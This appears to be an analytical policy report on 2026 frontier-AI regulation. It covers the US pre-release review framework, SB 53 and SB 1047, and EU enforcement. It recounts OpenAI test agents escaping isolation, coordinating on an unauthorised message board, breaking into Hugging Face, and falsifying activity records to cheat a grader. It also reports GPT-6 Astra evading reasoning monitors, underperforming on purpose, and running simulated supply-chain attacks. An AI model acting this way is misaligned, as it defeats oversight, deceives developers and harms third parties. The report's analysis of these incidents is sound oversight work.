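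Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* says the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

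On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The government's index of the records, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's defence in August of keeping an unclassified document private. The government may have classified the framework later, or may regard only parts of it as classified, but outsiders can't tell from the index.

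### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the government had created a licensing system without calling it one. Adam Conner's article for the center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But it says the government had decided what standard a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal website Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

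Critics on the right made a similar complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, and a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before the directive against Anthropic. Its cooperation therefore does not prove that the directive frightened it. Testimony from Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, is better evidence for the critics, because he described a penalty for staying out of the voluntary process, which makes developers less free to refuse. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our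 disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the executive order's process.

The arrangement is still unusual for a licensing system, which would ordinarily have a published standard, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a way to appeal. Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence but not what criteria the application had to meet, and OpenAI had no formal procedure to follow.

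Transformer agreed that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called this version of licensing "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". It also raised the possibility that the administration was trying to crush a company it disliked, though it said the motive was hard to tell. There was reason for suspicion, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California later found that designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

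The government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, and this is some evidence against a purely political motive. It sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but that could be because Anthropic had already refused to pause. If the government had published its criteria, outsiders could have checked whether it treated the two companies equally. Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the directive by publicising how dangerous its models were. Fortune (2026) quoted the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Political hostility may have made officials act faster without being their main reason.

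The administration has a reasonable case for some of the secrecy. If it published its cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worried American agencies most. It can also argue that new models appear faster than agencies can write regulations. Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But neither argument justifies hiding the procedure. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long they have and how a developer can contest it without revealing the tests.

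Another response is to keep the order's basic process and make it compulsory by law. The order already provides for government testers, a limited review period and early release to organisations that defend important systems. Congress would need to add a duty to submit models, clear criteria and a right of appeal. Anthropic has taken a similar position. Even on the day of the directive, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it called for regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic would benefit from rules that also bound its competitors, but the Center for American Progress made a similar proposal, for a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Congress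 had passed no such law by the end of November.

### Speed without published rules

The federal government acted much faster than the other regulators in this report. It restricted Fable 5 three days after its release and seven weeks before the framework was due. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and in June the European Commission could not yet impose fines.

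If the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed Lutnick to restrict Fable 5, as the government held, it probably also allowed the Commerce Department to restrict Claude Opus 4 over biological weapons in May 2025, in which case the delay until June 2026 was not due to a missing statute. Officials did not try to restrict Opus 4. They acted once a model's cyber abilities alarmed them, and chose an old law they could use quickly over a new one that Congress would have had to debate.

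Acting fast also did harm, because the controls were so broad. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 for two weeks from the organisations using it to find and fix flaws in their own software, even though the weakness was in the safeguards of a different product, Fable 5. A regulator with more precise powers could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique, or restricted Fable 5 alone.

The intervention also came late. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch and, by the official's account, had asked for a pause, but it made the request binding only after the public was using the model. With GPT-5.6 it intervened before general release, which caused far less disruption.

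Neither case shows whether the government can recognise the right moment to act. The government has not disclosed how dangerous it found either model, and the NSA's threshold is also classified, so the public cannot check whether either model crossed it. In May 2025, outsiders had to trust Anthropic's judgement about Claude Opus 4, but they could read its reasons in the system card. The government published no equivalent for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

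## July to September 2026: a break-in by OpenAI's agents tests California's and Europe's rules

The White House cleared GPT-5.6 for general release in early July 2026, and OpenAI set the launch for 9 July. In the same week, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual filters against cyberattacks switched off. During the test, agents (AI models that carry out long tasks using software tools) reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

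SB 53 had been in force for six months, but California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. The EU had broader rules on incidents, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August.

### The break-in

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI began launching the agents on 7 July and eventually launched tens of thousands. It meant each to work alone, with no direct internet access. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were, by mistake, impossible to break into with the specified flaw. Agents stuck on an impossible task often looked for a way to cheat.

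On the evening of 8 July some agents set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model OpenAI was about to launch.

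Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the attackers were its own models and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". It later added that the agents had used exposed login details to get into four accounts at four other services. It also said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which it had never meant to release.

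The accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut down the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Both could be true, since the security team could have noticed the activity without realising it was linked to the attack. But a developer cannot report an incident it has not recognised, so reporting deadlines depend on how well the company monitors its own models.

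### What the outside investigators could not examine

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from the inquiry by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI let them into its offices for six days in total. It gave them about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

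OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure by agents between 13 and 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation or what it planned to fix. According to Mission Local, the company had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, so the excluded period before 26 June may contain the most important evidence about whether it should have stopped.

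OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A larger weakness was that there was too much material for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They found no case of the model lying to them but could not rule it out.

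METR depends on good relations with developers, and Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged knowing, as they drafted the report, that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stood by their conclusions. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not assess how OpenAI managed the risk. A regulator would want to know about both, and California's regulator had no report from OpenAI to start from.

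### Why California received no report

Two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, the state office that receives incident reports, told the committees that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The table applies the definition of a critical safety incident from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) to what happened in July.

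| What SB 53 requires | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No public account mentions stolen weights or injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, but no deaths and no reported loss near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control for several days, but no injuries | No |
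| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified small parts of their own activity records during a test of hacking | Arguable |

The clause on loss of control describes the event best, and the only reason it does not apply is that nobody was hurt. This condition is easy to overlook, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's note for businesses, lists "loss of control" as an example of what developers must report without mentioning injury. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also covered loss of control that damaged property. Since the law's definition of property includes intangible property, a break-in that compromised a company's data and systems might well have qualified under that draft.

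The clause on catastrophic risk does not apply because the break-in was too small. The agents did show two of the behaviours in the definition, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evading their developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even if the break-in revealed such a risk, the clause covers only harm that results when the risk materialises, and a limited intrusion is hard to describe as harm of that kind.

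Cal OES's conclusion looks less secure on the clause about deception. SB 53 excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and the agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. Testing for one dangerous behaviour should not excuse a developer from reporting a different, unexpected one.

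There was also evidence of deception. Many agents expected an automated grader to read their activity records, so they researched how to alter the records to make cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. OpenAI had initially described the break-in as an attempt to obtain the test's answers, but the investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the grader worked. If so, the attack on Hugging Face was part of an effort to deceive OpenAI.

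OpenAI would still have had good arguments against reporting. A grader that scores a test may not count as "controls or monitoring". The successful falsification that investigators saw was all small in scale and easy to spot. The agents escaped their isolation mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not necessarily deceptive. Above all, SB 53 requires the deception itself to show materially increased catastrophic risk, but does not explain how to judge that.

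A careful lawyer could therefore have advised OpenAI either way. But Snow gave Cal OES's answer 16 days before METR published the evidence of falsified records. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had already revealed at a security conference in Las Vegas that the models worked together through message boards. With better access to the facts, Cal OES might have reached the same conclusion, but it should have asked about deception before deciding that nothing was reportable.

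Under SB 53, the state might have learned more about the break-in through one other route, the confidential summaries that OpenAI must send Cal OES about risks from its internal use of models. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the office's position, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, but it does not explain why a model's escape and attack on another company should not be reportable.

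Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard to check because the system is secretive. If Cal OES has received no incident reports, outsiders cannot tell whether no qualifying incident has happened or a company has failed to report one. The office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

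California already requires companies to disclose when hackers have breached their data, but that duty falls on the victim, in this case Hugging Face. SB 53 could have required the developer to explain why its model attacked Hugging Face, but legislators had limited that duty to more harmful events. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi (2026) writes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One member of the report's writing group has since moved to Cal OES.

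### The attorneys general

On 3 August, a week before the hearing, the attorneys general of 15 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they accused the company of failing to check that its supposedly isolated test was isolated. They said earlier warning signs had put it "on notice", including a case in which an agent left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

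They made three main demands:

- preserve all records of the break-in, earlier unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents, and staff concerns about test safety
- protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activity
- stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking, until OpenAI can show that it runs them in a controlled way

The demand for records has the most force, because a company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter risks court sanctions. The attorneys general could not simply order OpenAI to stop testing. They cited consumer protection and data privacy laws that OpenAI "may have violated", and none of their states had a frontier-model law in force.

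Stopping the tests permanently would have removed some of the best evidence about how dangerous the models were, without making them less capable. A developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed a cybersecurity threshold unless it tries to make the model hack, and leaving the filters on gives a misleading result. The letter did allow OpenAI to resume testing once it had proper controls.

Criminal law is also hard to apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and treat it as a probable violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that federal law punishes people who intentionally access computers without authority. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face, and there is no public evidence that anyone at the company wanted them to.

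California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he then issued a subpoena covering a series of incidents. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over material that it would not show to invited researchers. Bonta could ask what OpenAI knew in May, who knew it, and why testing continued.

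Bonta may also have a case under SB 53 even if Cal OES was right about reporting. If OpenAI's framework promised particular controls for internal testing and the company did not apply them, he could seek a penalty without showing that the break-in was a critical safety incident. The strength of that case would depend on how much OpenAI had promised.

### More incidents come to light

The break-in was one of several incidents. On 20 July, the day before its announcement, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company paused that model.

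Anthropic then searched 141,000 of its test logs. Kyla Guru, its cyber threats policy manager, told the California hearing that the company found three cases in which staff had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models, apparently still treating the situation as an exercise, used very basic techniques to get into the systems of real organisations. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, records her saying that no customer data was affected and that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the behaviour. The company halted the testing, told the organisations and brought in an outside group to review the cases.

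Anthropic looked for these cases because OpenAI had published its own. This is a strong practical argument for reporting near misses, since one company's account can show others what to search for. An incident report from OpenAI under SB 53 would not have had the same effect, because those reports go to Cal OES in confidence.

Meta later disclosed that its agents had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, which appears to be the same case. On 11 September, researchers published details of another attack by OpenAI agents in May. It targeted RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

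These cases vary in seriousness. Anthropic's resulted from a staff mistake, not a deliberate escape, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found their own way out. The two May incidents are especially damaging for OpenAI because they came before the Hugging Face break-in. They suggest that the company already knew, or at least could have discovered, that agents were acting without authorisation when it launched tens of thousands more in July. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these other incidents either.

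Better security would help with some of these failures, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that it would not be enough on its own to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, regulators will need to know about escapes from testing as well as harm done by released products.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

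Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, changed his emphasis as more details emerged. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

The bill's text supports him on reporting. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in any of several ways, including a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's technical or administrative controls. The July break-in fits both descriptions, and neither required anyone to have been hurt.

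OpenAI could have argued that agents cheating on a test did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, which for cyberattacks meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. An attorney general would have had a strong reply, because the agents had shown that they could escape, cooperate in the hundreds and compromise a well-known technology company without human direction. OpenAI could also have disputed whether the research model was large and expensive enough to be covered, although this defence would have been weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol.

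The case that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in is weaker. A report due 72 hours after OpenAI recognised the incident would have reached the state at about the same time as the company's public announcement. The bill's ban on dangerous models applied to release, not to a developer's own testing. Its "full shutdown" requirement would have helped only if someone had noticed the break-in in time to stop it.

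The bill's yearly audits, due to begin in January 2026, might have made more of a difference. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to prevent this kind of loss of control. An auditor might have noticed that the test environment was poorly isolated, but only if OpenAI's safety protocol covered that environment and the auditor examined it in time.

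The best argument for Wiener's bill is that it might have alerted the state to the earlier incidents in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to recognise the incidents when they happened, and they would have had to meet the bill's definition. Both conditions are uncertain. Using a wiki as a message board, for example, does not obviously increase the risk of mass casualties. Even so, a rule based on increased risk would have given OpenAI a reason to consider reporting, whereas SB 53's injury requirement gives a company an easy reason not to report.

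A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "very roughly" two years. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, also called the veto of SB 1047 a mistake. Both were clearly sympathetic to stricter rules, but OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which it said was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true, because the yearly review that SB 53 requires covers only the definitions that decide which models and developers the law applies to. SB 53 has no process for reviewing its definition of a critical safety incident, which kept the break-in out of the reporting system, though the Legislature can still amend it.

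The governor's actions suggest he saw a need for more. In September he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject SB 1047 in 2024, calling its concerns "hypothetical". When Mission Local asked them about the break-in, most declined to comment or did not respond, but Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate AI, and wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training he blamed for the incident.

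Khanna has a point that one national rule would be better than several state rules, particularly when an incident in California affects people elsewhere. But Congress still had no such law in July 2026, so California's choice in 2024 was between a state law and no law. Nobody has died in the kind of mass-casualty attack SB 1047 was meant to prevent, but the word "hypothetical" no longer describes a model escaping its developer's control and attacking a third party.

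### Europe's new powers

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Cornelißen (2026) describes the four main powers in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
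| 93 | Order a developer to meet its duties or reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's powers are much stronger than California's. The Commission can investigate without first proving that a developer broke its own framework, and it can act against the model as well as the company. It can fine a developer for giving misleading answers or denying access to a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that it can also fine a developer solely for refusing a request for information.

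The Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue before ordering a developer to act. The developer can use it to offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Similarly, the US Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic in June in exchange for promises. But a developer based or selling in Europe would know in advance which powers the regulator had and how it could use them.

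The AI Office also opened three channels for learning about problems that companies do not volunteer. Two take complaints, one from the public and one from businesses that build on the models, and the third lets whistleblowers report in confidence. These channels could be valuable, since the July break-in showed how much a developer can control what outsiders see.

The office had few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. A year earlier, the drafters of the EU code had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. A small team can read a developer's reports and hire outside experts to help with tests. But the METR inquiry suggests that one serious incident could quickly overwhelm it. In that inquiry, three researchers helped by a powerful model could not read all the records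 from a single week.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen gives a less precise but compatible date, the end of August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents general-purpose AI developers and saw the process at first hand. Other accounts place the requests nearer to September, perhaps because news of them spread later.

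More than 30 companies received one. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said some questions concerned safety and security, especially for the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties under Article 55.

The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, so they should not be read as a response to the break-in. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. The office seems to have used its first formal power to learn about developers it knew little about. That is sensible for a new regulator, and it addresses a weakness of voluntary testing, which misses companies that don't take part. It also left the best-known incident of the summer to private conversations.

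### Did OpenAI have to tell Brussels?

OpenAI had signed the EU code, whose incident rules fit the break-in far better than California's. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest that its models were involved, so its first report was due by 26 July.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The research model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents was, according to OpenAI, an internal prototype that it never intended to release. If no other model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the break-in to the EU.

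That argument is much harder to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and which OpenAI was selling to the public. OpenAI might reply that the copies in the test were not the product it sold, because they had fewer filters. But under the code, developers must assess a model's full abilities as well as its protected version, so it would be odd if a breach stopped counting because the developer had removed the protection. The code probably did require a report, though a future incident involving only an unreleased model might not require one.

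Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from "a company blog post". He also wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Even if Benifei is right and OpenAI treated the regulator no better than the general public, the company may not have broken the rules, because it could have published its statement on 21 July and still filed a report within the five days. A complaint from a member of Parliament also does not establish what OpenAI had told the AI Office privately. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones.

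On 26 July 2026, the Commission was also still a week away from being able to fine a company for missing the deadline. The reporting duty had existed since August 2025, but EU legislators had written a year's delay into the Act before fines could begin. Benifei's complaint is therefore partly about that delay.

His criticism applies more strongly to the wiki in Graz. OpenAI's agents used it in May, and the company confirmed this publicly on 5 September. Two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. Cornelißen cites a report by The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership had known about the case for weeks before confirming it. If OpenAI filed only after journalists asked about the wiki, the Commission would have reason to question whether the company reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

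It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the case at all. Agents posted messages on someone else's wiki, which is much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face and may not count as a serious incident under the Act or the code. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution. If so, the European rules led a company in doubt to report to the regulator, which California's rules did not.

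### The Commission's warning

A journalist asked about OpenAI's agents at the Commission's press briefing on 11 September. Regnier answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said that in extreme cases, and where necessary, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. He also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced".

That last claim was premature. The Commission had held its powers for less than six weeks and had so far announced only requests for information. Still, the threat was more credible than any Cal OES could have made, because the Commission had the legal power to do what Regnier described. It could also order a recall without waiting for a death or a billion-dollar loss.

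By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access to two of the most capable models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and was testing both. The tests would give European officials an independent view of what the models could do if they escaped, but would not show how the companies had contained their agents in May or July.

Regnier also hinted at what the Commission expected from OpenAI's report on the wiki, saying that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. The Commission has not published the report or said whether it found OpenAI's planned measures adequate. No European fine, order or recall over the incidents had become public by early December.

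## August to December 2026: a Critical rating, and developers that slow down on their own

On 7 August 2026, five days after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of its two capability levels. On 1 September it said Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The Commission and the US Commerce Department both had powers they could have used against the release, but neither is publicly known to have used them. Developers imposed their own limits that autumn. OpenAI shelved a finished model, Anthropic delayed its next training run, and both companies withheld methods they had found for attacking widely used cryptography.

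### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests.

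OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an attack.

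In assessments led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the host computer once a hardened browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had not managed a complete browser exploit by itself. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the outside security company Irregular, reports a similar jump. On Irregular's tests against real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, though neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

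Astra was clearly much better at hacking than its predecessor. It is less certain whether it met the definition, because the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems and OpenAI's post describes full attacks on one browser and one operating system. The post also does not explain how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI seems to have rated Astra cautiously, but it did say that the model had crossed a threshold, which none of the companies that gave warnings in 2025 had said about their models.

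### What OpenAI paused

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But on 7 August it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting on 18 August.

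OpenAI's longest interruptions were a response to an accident, the Hugging Face break-in, and began before the company had any concern about the Critical threshold. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise. The company can argue that on 7 August it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and that it resumed work only under new controls. But outsiders cannot check which jobs continued or whether the controls were adequate. California probably could not have penalised a breach anyway, because OpenAI designates a separate document as its SB 53 framework.

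OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which a model used software tools. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

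### The case for releasing it

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from malicious users and from the model acting without permission. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring to catch requests that the model did not refuse. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

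OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by recreating the conditions of the July break-in and giving each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI relied on monitors that read this reasoning as a second layer of defence, so that defence became less dependable as the model became more dangerous. OpenAI responded that Astra broke safety restrictions less often in the first place.

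On 28 September, 25 days after the release, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. It did so in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, creating fake identities and pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The model touched no real systems. OpenAI's test and AISI's measured how the model responded to different temptations, so both results can be right, but a regulator relying on OpenAI's account at launch would have had too favourable a picture of the model.

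### What the law required before release

By its developer's own rating, GPT-6 Astra was the most dangerous model released to the public while SB 53, the EU's enforcement powers and the federal review framework were all in place.

| Regime | What OpenAI had to do before release | Power to stop the release | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a summary of its risk assessments and follow its own legal framework | None; California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation afterwards | None |
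| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce the risks, arrange outside testing where possible, and send the AI Office a report justifying the release | The Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU | None |
| US federal review | Nothing compulsory; if OpenAI took part, give the government access for up to 30 days | The Commerce Department could try to impose a licence requirement, as it did on Claude Fable 5 | None |

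SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California anything on 7 August, because legislators had dropped the duty to report a first threshold crossing within 15 days. That duty would clearly have applied to Astra, since OpenAI said the model met the threshold. But if the 15 days had run from the 1 September statement, the report would not have been due until 16 September, almost two weeks after the launch.

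The EU code, which OpenAI had signed, had the strictest requirements. OpenAI could not skip outside testing by claiming that Astra was as safe as an earlier model, because it had just said the opposite. Under the code, OpenAI also needed a risk tier that Astra had not reached. The Preparedness Framework has no cyber level above Critical, so OpenAI would have had to define one for the EU unless it had already done so in its confidential filings. The AI Office could have challenged the company's reasoning, but OpenAI did not need its approval to launch.

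The Commission's small evaluation team would have had to move unusually quickly to act before the launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI declined to say when the broad release would be. The release came two days later. The Commission could still have restricted the model after the launch.

The federal government could act fastest, as it had shown with Fable 5, though on doubtful legal grounds. Astra looks like the kind of model the government's secret framework was written for. OpenAI had promised in August to let government agencies test the model, so officials may have reviewed it and been satisfied. But only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the public release, so a full 30-day review would have had to start before the warning. If officials did approve the release, they published no reasons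 to compare with OpenAI's.

The release may still have been justified. Astra had stronger safeguards than the model it replaced, and defenders had a good reason to want it. To decide whether to allow the release, a regulator would have needed independent tests of those safeguards, especially of whether users could get past them and whether the monitors still worked. None of the three regimes required such tests before release.

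### UK AISI's test of 1 December

After Claude Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's small simulated network in April, the institute built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest, which has stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two models, in November.
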